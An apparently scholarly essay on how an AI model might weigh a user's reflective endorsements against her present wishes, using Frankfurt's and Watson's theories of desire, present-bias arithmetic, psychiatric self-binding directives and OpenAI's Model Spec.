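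In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the relevant passage and summarises the guidance around it. OpenAI wants its models to consider how a user might respond to relevant information, to consequences she has overlooked, or to a chance to think more carefully. Its example is an angry email the user might on reflection regret sending. When the model expects that she would not endorse her request on reflection, it should check with her, but it may not treat "its prediction of what the user might eventually decide" as a decision she has already made.

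That restriction gives hypothetical endorsement a limited role. A prediction that the user would disapprove is a reason to ask her, and her actual decision then settles the matter. OpenAI's stated worry is about a model that privately works out what someone "really" wants and acts on its conclusion. Asking the user avoids much of the difficulty over ideal conditions, because a mistaken prediction leads only to one unnecessary question. But it gives less protection to people whose judgement fails them when they are asked.

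One of OpenAI's examples resembles the betting app. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who has asked ChatGPT to stop her from ordering sweets on impulse and later asks it to order a chocolate fondant. ChatGPT should ask one question and then place the order if she confirms she wants an exception. If she is ordering cupcakes for her child's class, it should ask nothing, because her instruction didn't cover that. Heitzig and Potham predicted that their power-maximising AI would behave similarly, checking an instruction once and then obeying it.

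OpenAI's model would therefore follow what the user actually endorses at the time of the order, after a pause in which she can recall what she said earlier. This seems right for chocolate. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new Spec is that many of its new examples have overdetermined answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The chocolate example would be harder if the user had also told ChatGPT to refuse even if she confirmed, as Ulysses told his crew to do.

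Neither document reliably describes what the models do. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution's ideals. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec and is exploring training methods that would help them internalise it.

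## Why an endorsing desire should have authority over other desires

Under the endorsement criterion, an assistant should side with the woman's wish not to be moved by her urge to bet. But that wish is also just a desire, and it isn't obvious why it should outrank the urge merely because it is about the urge. Critics raised this objection within a few years of Frankfurt's article. He and others gave different answers, which would require an assistant to look for quite different evidence about its user.

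### The regress objection

If the woman's disapproval of her betting counts only when she endorses that disapproval, she needs a third-order desire to support the second-order one, a fourth-order desire to support the third, and so on without end. If her disapproval counts without further support, then a desire can be fully her own even though no higher desire supports it, and Frankfurt has to explain why the urge to bet can't be her own in the same way.

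Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asked whether someone could be a wanton about her second-order desires. The woman might want to be a person who never bets and also one who is relaxed about small pleasures, and not care which desire prevails. Second-order volitions are themselves desires, so adding them to a conflict only serves, in Watson's phrase, to "increase the number of contenders".

Irving Thalberg made a similar argument against Dworkin. According to *Constructing the Inner Citadel*, he argued that procedural independence requires a person's identification with her desires to be autonomous, which takes another act of identification at a higher level, and that act has to be procedurally independent too. Thalberg's broader question, in *Hierarchical Analyses of Unfree Action* (1978), was what distinguishes desires that come from childhood conditioning, brainwashing or addiction from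 desires that nobody worries about. In *Autonomy and the split-level self* (1986), Marilyn Friedman asked why anyone should assume that higher-order desires make up a person's true self, when other people may have trained that person to have them.

Stefaan Cuypers, who defends Frankfurt in *Autonomy beyond Voluntarism* (2000), separates three problems that are easy to confuse. The regress problem is that the series of endorsements never ends. The incompleteness problem is that, wherever the series does end, the last endorsement lacks the backing that the theory requires for everything below it. The authority problem is to explain why a higher desire should govern a lower one.

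The regress problem matters least to an assistant, which can stop asking questions. A plausible answer to the incompleteness problem is that nobody chooses her first values. Copp argues in *Autonomy and the Social Construction of Values* that bringing up a child creates someone capable of autonomy, even though the child didn't choose her values autonomously. The authority problem is harder to set aside, because an assistant faces it whenever one person wants two incompatible things.

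### Commitment, wholeheartedness and satisfaction

Frankfurt anticipated the regress in 1971, conceding that the series of higher-order desires has no theoretical limit and that perhaps only common sense and "a saving fatigue" keep a person from extending it indefinitely. But he thought she could end it without being arbitrary by identifying decisively with one of her first-order desires. That commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, and in making it she decides that no further question about it remains.

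Watson replied that this is just an arbitrary refusal to consider desires of a still higher order. He added that if the commitment is what matters, it could just as well be a commitment to a course of action, which would make the orders of desire unnecessary. Norris (2010), in *Frankfurt on Second-Order Desires and the Concept of a Person*, makes the related complaint that Frankfurt never explains what makes a higher-level endorsement binding if it validates itself by stopping the regress.

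Decisiveness is at least fairly easy to observe, but it shows only that a person has stopped questioning a decision, and they may have stopped too soon. The woman is decisive when she tells her assistant that she is finished with betting and doesn't reopen the subject, but a man who decides after a quarrel never to speak to his brother again may be just as decisive.

In 1987 Frankfurt tried to say when a person is justified in no longer questioning a desire. He held that she endorses a desire decisively if she does so without reservation, believing that no further accurate inquiry would change her mind. Someone who has added up a column of figures twice stops checking for the same reason. An assistant could test for this by showing the woman something she hasn't considered, such as her total losses for the year, and seeing whether she changes her mind.

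The test fails in a case that *Constructing the Inner Citadel* raises against Frankfurt. A hypnotist makes a man identify with a desire and instructs him to keep identifying with it even after he learns about the hypnosis. Nothing he is told will change his mind, so he passes the test. Frankfurt could require the man's confidence to be reasonable, but then the endorsement's authority would come from that reasonableness, and Frankfurt would need an account of what is reasonable to want.

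Wholeheartedness, the other idea in Frankfurt's 1987 essay, concerns whether the rest of a person's will goes along with her decision. As *Autonomy beyond Voluntarism* interprets it, a decision can fail to be wholehearted because the person has deceived herself about what she wants, or because she then does something else. An assistant could look for evidence of wholeheartedness, such as whether the woman who says she has stopped has also removed her card details from the app. But the unwilling addict doesn't act on his decision either, since he takes the drug every time. If that disqualifies his endorsement, the criterion no longer protects him, even though his is the case it was supposed to handle best.

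Frankfurt later answered the regress with the idea of satisfaction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describe as an absence of "restlessness or resistance" in response to one's motives. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) states more exactly that the endorsing desire counts as long as the person has no aversion to it at a still higher level. This is a neat reply because an absence isn't a further desire and so needs no endorsement. The woman doesn't have to approve of her disapproval of her betting, as long as she doesn't object to that disapproval.

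But people lack objections for many reasons. A person may have thought about her attitude and found nothing wrong with it, but she may also be exhausted or sedated, or may never have imagined that she could object.

Satisfaction is also hard to infer from a log. Suppose the woman tries to lift the block four times in a week. She may no longer be satisfied with her rule because she has come to think it too strict. Or her opinion of it may not have changed, and she has just had a difficult week. The assistant would have to ask her, and she might not know.

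In other work Frankfurt grounded identification in caring, and especially in love. Whittingham explains in *Towards a Horizontal Theory of Autonomy* that, on this view, the things a person cannot help caring about give her binding reasons and limit what she can bring herself to do. *Autonomy beyond Voluntarism* combines caring with decision, holding that a person's decisions genuinely commit her only if she cares about something, but that she can care about something without having decided to. So the woman's decision to stop betting would get its authority from her friends, her sister, or whatever else she cares about that the betting damages. An assistant could find evidence of what she cares about in what she returns to and protects over several years, but it would find little in a single conversation. It would also need some way to distinguish the things she cannot help loving from her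 compulsions.

### What a person values

Watson thought the mistake was to look for a special kind of desire. He distinguished wanting something from valuing it, meaning thinking it good or worthwhile, and held that these are independent sources of motivation. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet even though he sees nothing good in the injury, not even a small good that other considerations outweigh.

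On this account, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would put forward, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life. Most of them concern what to do. The woman first judges that an evening with her friends is worth more than an evening of betting, and her wish not to be moved by the urge to bet follows from that judgement. Her second-order volition has authority because of the judgement, not because it is second-order.

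This also gives Watson a reply to the regress. A person can reject any one of her values, but only by relying on others, and if she rejected them all she would have no standpoint from which to judge anything. The argument shows that she must have some values, but not that each of them should prevail over what she most strongly wants. The philosopher Sarah Buss has also argued that theories of this kind face a vicious regress of their own. *In Defense of the Platonic Model* (Mitchell-Yellin, 2014) defends Watson's version against her objection.

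Whittingham groups Watson with Frankfurt because both give one part of a person authority over the rest and, in her view, neither explains how that part exercises its authority. She thinks autonomy comes in degrees, depending on how wide a range of considerations a person brings to a decision. An assistant following her view would ask whether the woman was thinking only about the next match or also about the rent.

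Watson warns that the distinction between valuing and desiring is not easy to draw "in behavioral terms", because someone who values a thing is also disposed to try to get it, and one desire can have several sources. A person may want to eat because she is hungry, because she enjoys it, or because she wants to be well nourished. An assistant that only sees her order dinner can't tell which of these reasons she has.

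One of his contrasts does suggest a question for the assistant. A man who chooses celibacy as the most fulfilling life for him may still think that sex has something to be said for it, so he loses something by giving it up. Another man believes that his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil, and for him giving them up is no loss. The assistant could ask the woman whether she would miss anything if her interest in betting vanished overnight. If she says no, she doesn't value betting, and a permanent block takes away nothing she cares about. If she says she would miss watching a match with ten pounds on it, she values betting but values other things more, and a spending limit may suit her better.

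Her choice of words would be a poorer guide. Watson describes people whose upbringing has left them averse to divorce. They express this aversion in moral language and feel guilty about defying it, although they no longer see any justification for staying married. An assistant that searched such a person's messages for "should" and "wrong" would mistake inherited guilt for values. It could make the opposite mistake about someone who spends every Sunday watching television that she thinks is worthless, and conclude that the habit isn't hers even though she may be quite at ease with it.

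### Policies for one's own desires

In *Autonomy and Hierarchy* (2010), Michael Bratman asks what it is for a person herself to direct her action, and why this should be closely connected with a hierarchy of motives. His answer relies on plans. People make general plans, or policies, as well as particular ones, and some policies concern their own desires. The woman might have a policy of never treating her wish to bet as a reason for anything. Bratman calls these self-governing policies. He argues that they have authority because they organize a person's life over time. The woman saves, makes promises and arranges her weeks on the assumption that she will keep to hers.

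This reply explains why a settled attitude should count for more than a passing one of the same order, which the other replies leave unclear. It also relies on evidence that an assistant is likely to have, since policies show up in standing instructions, budgets, repeated refusals and arrangements with other people. If the woman has moved her salary to an account that the app can't reach and told her sister why, her assistant can be fairly confident that she has a policy about betting.

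A policy can organise a life badly, though. Suppose a man has refused every invitation for ten years because he regards his wish for company as a weakness. His self-governing policy is very stable, and all his habits fit around it. Bratman's account gives good grounds for saying that the policy is his. The argument for the endorsement criterion failed to separate that question from whether an assistant serves him by helping him turn down the next invitation.

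### Cases where the endorsement is the worse guide

The best-known case of this kind comes from Mark Twain's novel *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck is helping Jim escape from slavery. He has learnt that a slave is somebody's property, so he believes he is doing wrong, and he sets out to hand Jim over. When two men ask him who is on his raft, he can't do it, and he lies to protect Jim. He concludes that he is too weak to do right.

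By every test considered so far, Huck's principle is his own and his sympathy is foreign to him. He wants to be moved by his sense of duty, which meets Frankfurt's test, and in a cool moment he would say that helping a slave escape is theft, which meets Watson's. Yet nearly all readers think his sympathy is the best thing about him. If Huck asked an assistant to strengthen his resolve, it should refuse for Jim's sake, and the endorsement criterion allows this. But even with Jim's interests set aside, it is hard to believe that Huck would have been more himself if he had turned Jim in.

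Friedman's example involves no third party. As *Constructing the Inner Citadel* retells it, a woman was brought up on the principle that housework is her duty. She hates washing the dishes but makes herself do it. Her resistance seems to reveal more of her than the principle does. The man whose church taught him to be ashamed of wanting other men is in the same position, and so is Watson's man who blames the devil, at least if his desires are harmless. An assistant will find it hard to help these people because they still believe what they were taught. It can more easily help someone who no longer believes it but still feels guilty, since he can say that he wants to lose the guilt.

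In other cases the person feels no inner resistance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* discusses Thomas Hill's example of the Deferential Wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and moves city for his job. She seldom forms interests of her own, and when she does, "she counts them as less important than her husband's". Andrea Westlund points out that the wife seems to identify wholeheartedly with her deference, so by Frankfurt's standard she is autonomous. Susan Babbitt replies that habitual servility defines the wife's sense of herself, and that the concept of autonomy doesn't apply to such a self.

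If the wife told her assistant to decline any invitation that might inconvenience her husband, the assistant would find in her the decisiveness, satisfaction and stable policy that these accounts require. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a similar woman to suggest that autonomy also requires a capacity to reflect critically on one's higher-order values. This raises the question of whether she must endorse those values through further reflection, which brings back the regress.

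Narrow options can produce the same contentment. In Jon Elster's example, a fox finds he can't reach some grapes and decides he doesn't want them. Elster calls this adaptive preference formation, an unconscious process that spares the fox the discomfort of wanting what he can't have. He contrasts it with character planning, in which someone deliberately shapes her wants to fit her circumstances. *Constructing the Inner Citadel* treats character planning as compatible with autonomy and holds that whether a changed desire is autonomous depends on what caused the change. A woman who can't afford to travel may take up gardening and train herself to love it, and an outsider who saw only the result might mistake this for adaptive preference formation.

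Later writers applied the idea to people living under oppression. Martha Nussbaum describes Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed with a violent husband and saw the abuse as painful and bad, but part of a woman's lot. Ann Cudd writes of oppressed people who develop "deformed desires" for what oppresses them. Paul Benson's example, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia, is closer to what users ask assistants for. An eighteen-year-old student who is doing well at college feels bad about not having "the right look" and spends a lot of time and money on her hair, make-up and figure.

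Here the option measures have an advantage over endorsement. The fox no longer wants the grapes and is content not to want them, so the endorsement criterion gives his assistant no reason to fetch a ladder. An assistant that counted options would fetch one, because a fox with a ladder can reach more outcomes. His old preference was probably sour grapes if he then eats them, and his own if he still walks past. This test burdens him little, since he can ignore the ladder. It works less well for the Deferential Wife, who already has plenty of invitations and declines them.

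### The charge of paternalism

Anyone who uses these cases to discount a person's endorsements has to decide whose to discount, and the people chosen may reasonably object. The philosopher Uma Narayan describes the Pirzadi, a community of Sufi women in India who live in relative seclusion and veil in public. They say this limits their education and movement and makes them depend on men, but they also see benefits, including a reputation for modesty and a higher standing than other Muslim women. Narayan warns against treating such women as "compliant dupes of patriarchy". She counts a choice as autonomous if a normal adult makes it without serious cognitive or emotional impairment and without outright coercion.

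Friedman, whose own example did much to discredit higher-order desires, argues similarly in later work that a woman who stays with an abusive partner may have thought critically about leaving and rejected it. That would be enough, on her view, for autonomy.

Serene Khader gives another reason for caution in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (2020). She criticises theories on which a person counts as autonomous only if her social conditions meet some moral standard, and argues that using them to set limits on paternalism leads to perverse conclusions. If autonomy protects people from being overruled, and oppressed people don't have it, then the people who are overruled most often are left without that protection.

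This is a strong argument against an assistant that acts contrary to what its user endorses. It gives weaker support to the claim that her endorsement determines what serves her interests. Someone can think the Deferential Wife is making a mistake and still think nobody else is entitled to correct it by force. Narayan's undemanding test suits the question of when a state may interfere, but many of an assistant's choices fall short of interference, such as whether to mention an invitation before declining it.

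Westlund's own view is that a woman can freely commit herself to norms that subordinate her, provided that she is answerable to others for the commitment. This suggests a middle course for the assistant, which could ask the wife why her husband's plans should come first this time, and then do as she says. Asking is more respectful than a silent correction, and her answer may show whether she has a reason or has never looked for one. Asking every week, however, would amount to pressuring her to change her mind.

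The paternalism reply also has trouble with Huck and with the woman who hates the dishes, because their own desires conflict. Whichever side the assistant takes, it opposes something the person wants. Siding with her principle respects her, and siding with her resistance overrides her, only if we assume that the principle has authority, which is what the critics dispute.

### Three ways to remove a mismatch

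Suppose someone bets because of an urge she does not want to act on. She can change the first-order desire, for example by weakening the urge through therapy. She can change her endorsement by no longer minding that she bets. Or she can leave both attitudes as they are and use a gambling blocker to keep the urge from leading to action. All three bring her will into agreement with her second-order volition, as Frankfurt's account requires.

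*It's Easy Being Free* bases an argument against Frankfurt on the first two. It imagines a person who could, with enough therapy, bring her first-order volitions into line with her second-order ones. Defenders of Frankfurt would tell her to do so, but she could revise her second-order volitions instead, and the paper finds no principled argument against considering this. Revising them may even be more rational, because second-order volitions arguably respond better to reasons. There is also evidence that people readily change how they see themselves to escape cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding attitudes that clash. Free will would therefore be too easy to get if it required only that the two kinds of volition agree.

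Dworkin's example of the envious woman, who could stop minding her envy, already showed that a person's desires can come to agree in the wrong way. Responding to reasons seems to be the best ground for trusting an endorsement over a craving, because nobody argues herself out of a craving. But it also makes the endorsement easier to change, so an assistant might find it less work to talk the woman who bets into accepting her betting than to help her stop.

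The argument doesn't show that revising an endorsement is always illegitimate. By Elster's distinction, that depends on why the revision happens. If the woman with the app learns that her losses are trivial and decides that she has been too hard on herself, she has revised her view for a reason that concerns betting. If she stops minding because minding was unpleasant, she has done what the fox did, though her desires are just as harmonious as in the first case.

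Four of the cases can be set side by side. In each of them the person has a desire and disapproves of it.

| Person | Desire | Change that seems right | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with the betting app | To bet | Weaken the desire or block the app | Betting costs her money and evenings that she wants for other things |
| Man taught to be ashamed | To be with other men | Drop the disapproval | The desire harms nobody, and acting on it could make his life better |
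| Huck | To protect Jim | Drop the disapproval | His principle treats a man as property |
| Losing squash player | To hit his opponent | Leave both and finish the match | The urge will pass, and he isn't going to act on it |

Every row has the same structure, so the structure can't explain why the recommended changes differ. The differences come from the reasons, which concern money, harm, slavery and how long an urge lasts, not the order of a desire. Some critics of autonomy as an ideal call it an arbitrary kind of psychological harmony and think people should attend to whether their motives respond to reasons. *Autonomy and Orthonomy* replies to these critics. Their complaint seems justified if autonomy is only agreement between higher-order and lower-order desires.

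*Autonomy, Self-appraisal, and the Motive of Care* goes further and argues that autonomy comes from acting on one's substantive commitments, and that no procedure of rational reflection can confer it. That may be too strong, since people often discover their commitments through reflection. Still, it suggests that an assistant should treat a user's disapproval of her own desire as a sign that something is unsettled, and then consider her reasons. The woman's request for a block is persuasive because she can say what betting does to her savings and her evenings. "I just don't like that I do it" would be weaker support, though probably still enough for a block that she can lift.

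Grounds can also conflict. At eleven at night she may tell the assistant, perhaps correctly, that she has had a hard week, that she can afford twenty pounds and that the rule was meant for a worse time in her life.

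## Conflicts between a person's present and reflective selves

At noon the woman with the betting app asks her assistant to block every betting site on her phone. At midnight she orders it to unblock them. She means both instructions, and the assistant can't obey both. The endorsement criterion favours the desire she approves of, so it can settle the conflict only if she still disapproves of betting when she gives the second instruction, and by then she may have stopped disapproving.

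### The same bet at noon and at midnight

Economists explain many reversals like this by present bias, a tendency to give extra weight to immediate effects. In the simplest model, a person counts immediate effects in full and multiplies all later effects by the same fraction. Suppose a bet would give the woman pleasure worth 10 tonight and displeasure worth 15 tomorrow, from lost money and a miserable morning, and that she multiplies later effects by 0.5.

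At noon the pleasure and the cost both lie in the future, so she halves both:

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 15 = −2.5

At midnight the pleasure is immediate and only the cost is still to come:

10 − 0.5 × 15 = +2.5

She wants the block at noon and wants it gone at midnight, although she has learned nothing in between and expects the same pleasure and the same cost. With these figures, the reversal happens whenever her weight on later effects is below two thirds. Ordinary impatience, in which she discounts the future by a constant proportion for every hour of delay, would not produce this reversal. The pleasure and the cost would both matter more to her as midnight approached, but their ratio would stay the same, so she would want the bet at both times or at neither.

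Someone who weighed the two effects equally would value the bet at 10 − 15 = −5, so the woman judges correctly at noon that the bet isn't worth making. She judges it well because she is twelve hours away from it, not because she is wiser at noon in general. She would be just as biased about a scratch card on sale at lunchtime.

These numbers describe only what she wants. At midnight she may want to bet and still wish that she didn't, and then the criterion supports leaving the block in place. But her approval may have changed along with her desire. She may now think that an occasional bet is part of a full life, that she was being prim at noon, and that she is happy to be someone who bets. Actual endorsement then supports the block at noon and the bet at midnight. An assistant that asks each time whether she endorses betting will get sincere but opposite answers, and it will act just as it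 would have by following her urges.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a book about how to decide when one's values may change, Pettigrew (2018) observes that second-order preferences often change along with first-order ones. In one of his examples, a person prefers to be childless and approves of that preference, but as a parent would prefer having a child and approve of that. Asking about third-order preferences doesn't help, because they may change too. Like Frankfurt's critics, Pettigrew sees no principled reason to favor the higher-order preference when the two levels conflict.

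### Preferences about which preference should win

An assistant could ask the woman in advance how she wants it to handle the conflict. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, use the term meta-preferences for people's preferences about which of their conflicting preferences should take priority, and how much they would give up for that. Two people who dislike their betting equally may differ in how much they would give up to stop it. One may want the assistant to keep blocking her bets whatever she says at midnight, while the other would rather lose twenty pounds than spend half an hour arguing with it.

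Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong first-order preference. A man who loves football but would slightly prefer not to care about it would be rightly annoyed if his assistant cancelled his season ticket. They also point out that some people feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives, and cite research in which emotional decisions were more consistent than unemotional ones. Someone like this might ask the assistant to trust what he says when he is emotional over what he says when he is calm.

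But meta-preferences can also reverse within a day. At midnight the woman can tell the assistant to forget what she said at noon about ignoring her. The assistant then has contradictory instructions about which instruction to follow, and it needs a rule for choosing. It could follow her latest instruction, the one she gave when she was calmer, an earlier one she meant to be binding, or the one she will later be glad it followed.

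### The latest instruction

Obeying the latest instruction works best when the person has learned something new. Suppose the woman finds an email late in the evening from her bookmaker, warning that it will close inactive accounts at midnight. She has £300 in hers, so she tells the assistant to open the site so she can withdraw it. She didn't know about the deadline at noon, and would have made an exception if she had. An assistant that refused every late request because it assumed the urge to gamble was behind it would cost her £300.

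The rule also limits the harm an assistant can do by misreading its user, which is a good reason for the approach in OpenAI's chocolate example, where the model asks one question and then places the order. But on an ordinary midnight, obeying the latest instruction makes the woman's noon request useless on the very evenings she made it for. One confirming question will stop a person who opened the app out of habit, but the woman in the calculation values the bet at +2.5 and will confirm. The question would change her decision only if the immediate annoyance of answering it outweighed that 2.5.

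The assistant could instead ask what has changed since noon. If she mentions the £300, she has a reason she lacked earlier, and there is no real conflict between her two selves. If she says she really wants to bet, she has told it nothing new, because when she asked for the block she expected to want this. Many answers will fall in between. If she says she has had a hard week, that is a new fact of a sort, but she may have had hard weeks in mind when she asked for the block.

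### The calmer self

A man who is drunk and furious with his manager tells his assistant at midnight to send a letter of resignation. Waiting until morning would do him almost no harm, and he may lose his job if the letter is sent, so the assistant should clearly go by what he wants when he is calm. The same rule gives the right answer for the woman in the calculation.

Reflective endorsement fails as a criterion when a person's calm judgement is harsh. Suppose a man plans his week on Sunday afternoons and tells his assistant to decline all invitations, because he regards evenings out as a waste. On Friday a friend calls and he wants to go. The evening would bring him pleasure worth 10 and tiredness the next day worth −6, and he gives later effects half the weight of immediate ones. On Friday evening he therefore values going out at 10 − 0.5 × 6 = +7. On Sunday both effects are in the future,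 so if he counted the pleasure as 10 he would get 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = +2 and accept. Present bias therefore can't explain his instruction. He refuses because on Sunday he counts the pleasure as only 2, which gives 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −2. With both effects at full weight, going out is worth 10 − 6 = +4, so he would do well to go.

The assistant's records for this man look much like those for the woman who bets. Both contain a calm request to restrict something, followed by an urgent order to lift the restriction. The assistant could learn whether he underestimates his evenings by asking him on Sunday how much he expects to enjoy them and comparing his answer with what he says afterwards. But an ascetic may predict his enjoyment accurately and still think it worthless, in which case there is no factual mistake for the assistant to point out.

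Pettigrew describes a similar man, Giang, who values seriousness in everything he reads, watches and talks about. He would enjoy joining in his friends' jokes, but he considers it a waste of time. He would also like to value frivolity slightly more than he does. Further reflection has made him doubt his strictness, so an assistant that enforced his standards would ignore part of what he thinks on reflection. The man with the Sunday plan may have no such doubts.

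### Requests meant to bind

Ulysses told his crew in advance to ignore his later orders. The economist Thomas Schelling studied similar arrangements in ordinary life, and treated self-command as a kind of bargaining between a person's selves at different times. His *Self-Command in Practice, in Policy, and in a Theory of Rational Choice* (1984) describes a clinic in Denver that invited cocaine addicts to write letters incriminating themselves. A doctor, for example, might address a letter to the state medical board confessing his drug use. The clinic kept the letter and mailed it if a random test found cocaine.

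The letter leaves the patient able to take the drug but makes the consequences far worse. In the betting example, a penalty of P that falls tomorrow would change the woman's calculation at midnight to 10 − 0.5 × (15 + P), so it would deter her if P were greater than 5. If the penalty deters her, she never incurs it. She needs somebody else to hold her to the arrangement, because she can release herself from a promise to herself. An assistant could do this for her, as the clinic did for its patients and the crew did for Ulysses.

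In another of Schelling's cases, a pregnant woman asks her doctor to withhold anaesthetic during the birth, whatever she says at the time, and then begs for it in labour. If this is her first child, she made the request without knowing how much labour would hurt. It's hard to believe that the doctor should refuse her, because that would let her earlier self, who knew less, decide for the one who is suffering.

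The most developed form of self-binding is the psychiatric self-binding directive, in which a patient agrees in advance to compulsory admission or treatment during a future crisis. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a study from Germany, these directives differ from a patient's ordinary advance instructions because a member of the treatment team also signs them and the patient cannot revoke them in the circumstances for which they were written. Dutch law explicitly provides for such directives, but German law does not.

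*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of what patients think of the idea. In late 2017 the charity Bipolar UK emailed a questionnaire to the 20,134 people on its mailing list. Of those who completed it, 932 reported a professional diagnosis of bipolar disorder. They were asked whether it was a good idea for a person to state that her care plan should stand even if she no longer agreed with it during an episode of illness. Of these 932 people, 719 (77%) answered "definitely" or "probably" yes, 120 (13%) were neutral and 90 (10%) said no.

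The researchers then analysed written reasons from 565 of these people, nearly two thirds of whom had been in hospital for their mental health. In this group 463 (82%) supported self-binding, and 411 of them said that illness distorts their thinking. One wrote that a directive "gives back the power to me". Of the 65 who opposed it, 26 said their thinking during an episode was still valid. One opponent described mania as a happy and productive state that moved life forward, and said that severe depression led to far more destructive behaviour. About half of the opponents had practical worries, such as changing their minds while well and forgetting to update the directive.

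Only 5.61% of the people on the mailing list completed a questionnaire, counting carers as well as patients, so the percentages may not hold for patients in general. The question also began by saying that some people think self-binding is a good idea, which may have encouraged agreement. Most respondents presumably answered while they were well, so the survey doesn't show whether they would agree during an episode. It is still good evidence that people want the power to overrule themselves when ill. Many respondents had lived through both states, and clinicians had detained about a third of them at least once, so they knew better than most people what they were asking for.

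Many people who like the idea of planning ahead never make a formal plan. In the surveys covered by *Advance Decision Making in Bipolar*, a systematic review, only about 6 to 17 per cent of people with bipolar disorder had made a formal advance request for treatment or refusal of treatment under English law.

The psychiatric evidence applies only partly to betting. Most of the people who gave reasons assumed that a directive would take effect only once illness had impaired their capacity to make decisions about treatment. But at midnight the woman still understands the odds and knows what she can afford. According to Gergel and colleagues, the most controversial proposal in their field is to enforce a directive whether or not the patient has lost capacity. An assistant that held the woman to her noon request would be doing something similar, though the stakes are much lower because it would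 be keeping her off a website, not confining her to a hospital.

*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) provides closer evidence on everyday temptations, from a field experiment on social media use. In 2020, about 2,000 American adults recruited through Facebook advertisements installed an app on their phones that recorded screen time. A randomly chosen group could also set daily limits for Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and other apps. Reaching a limit blocked that app, and any change to the limit took effect only the next day. Using the feature was optional and unpaid, but 89% of the group used it. Over twelve weeks, the group's social media use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, compared with the control group. On average, participants would have paid $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks.

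The researchers used these results and an economic model to estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, accounted for 31% of participants' social media use. But access to limits raised a measure of wellbeing by only 0.04 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. The sample was not representative of American adults. The surveys also guided people through setting their limits, so an unexplained button in a settings menu would probably have done less. The estimated effect of self-control problems was under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%, so an assistant that imposed the same limit on everyone would burden many people who didn't need it.

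The one-day delay suits the woman's problem well. Suppose she can unblock betting sites at midnight for tomorrow night but not for tonight. The pleasure and the cost of tomorrow's bet both lie in the future, so she values it at −2.5 and leaves the block in place. If she has learned that her losses are smaller than she feared, and now puts the cost at 6, she values tomorrow's bet at 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = +2 and lifts the block. The delay distinguishes present bias from a real change of mind without requiring the assistant to judge her reasons. The delay fails when the opportunity won't last until tomorrow, as with the £300 and the woman in labour. It also works less well if betting still appeals to her at midnight as a way of life, since she may want the block gone for good.

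### Being glad afterwards

The remaining rule is to choose whichever option the person will be glad of afterwards. People often reason this way about themselves. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, recalls deciding one evening whether to work on her paper or go to a film. She realised she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should. An assistant might reason the same way about a user who asked it to keep her working and now wants the evening off.

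A person's expected gladness can't guide a choice if the choice itself corrupts that gladness. Harman imagines a drug that would lead her to make terrible choices while leaving her happy that she took it. She argues that reasoning from future gladness can fail even if we exclude such cases by counting only reasonable gladness that doesn't depend on misleading evidence. In her example, a fourteen-year-old girl is considering having a baby. If she has one now, she will love the child and reasonably be glad that she didn't wait. She will also be glad if she waits and has a different child in her twenties, and she should wait because she will then be more mature and can be a better mother.

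Harman also rejects the idea that both choices are reasonable if the girl will be glad either way, because her life will go so much better if she waits. Whom a person loves partly determines what she can reasonably prefer. Once the child exists, the girl's love for it gives her a good reason to be glad of her choice, but she doesn't have that reason before she conceives. Her later approval may be sincere and reasonable without showing that the earlier choice was right.

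Changes of character can have the same effect. In another of her cases, someone who likes challenging authority considers joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. He expects that service would make him tougher and more respectful of authority, and that he would come to value these traits. If he were later glad that he joined, it would be because of values he doesn't yet hold. Similarly, whether the woman's assistant unblocked the sites every night for a year or kept them blocked, she might become someone who is glad of what it did.

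Derek Parfit's Russian nobleman, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is a young socialist who will one day inherit vast estates and wants the land to go to the peasants. Because he fears that age will corrupt his ideals, he signs a document that will transfer the land automatically and that only his wife can cancel. He also makes her promise not to cancel it even if he later asks her to. Years later, he is no longer a socialist and asks her to cancel it.

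If the wife went by her husband's later approval, she would cancel the document, since he would be glad of it and might stay glad for the rest of his life. Parfit thinks she should keep her promise. Normally the person who received a promise can release the person who made it, but Parfit argues that the husband can't release her because, in an ethically important sense, the older man is no longer the person she promised.

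This is much less plausible for the woman who bets. Only twelve hours separate her noon and midnight selves, and they share nearly all their memories and values. Her request at noon deserves weight for a different reason, which is that she will probably hold the same view again tomorrow. She is likely to wake up and ask why her assistant gave in, whereas no later self of the nobleman will complain if his wife breaks her promise, because his ideals are gone for good.

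Before some choices, a person may be unable to imagine the future self whose approval she is trying to predict. L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that having a first child is such a choice. A woman can't know what being a mother will be like for her until she becomes one, and becoming one may change what she cares about, so she can't work out in the usual way how much she would value each outcome. An assistant could tell her, perhaps accurately, that most parents are glad they had children, but she would still have to decide whether she wants to become a person who feels that way.

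Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, denies that pregnancy and parenthood are so hard to imagine. Even if they are, she argues, a woman can choose rationally by relying on what others say about the value of these experiences. She also discusses the objection that parents may be unreliable witnesses. Because they are glad that their children exist, they may wrongly conclude that having them was the best choice. An assistant that based its advice on the testimony of earlier users would face the same problem.

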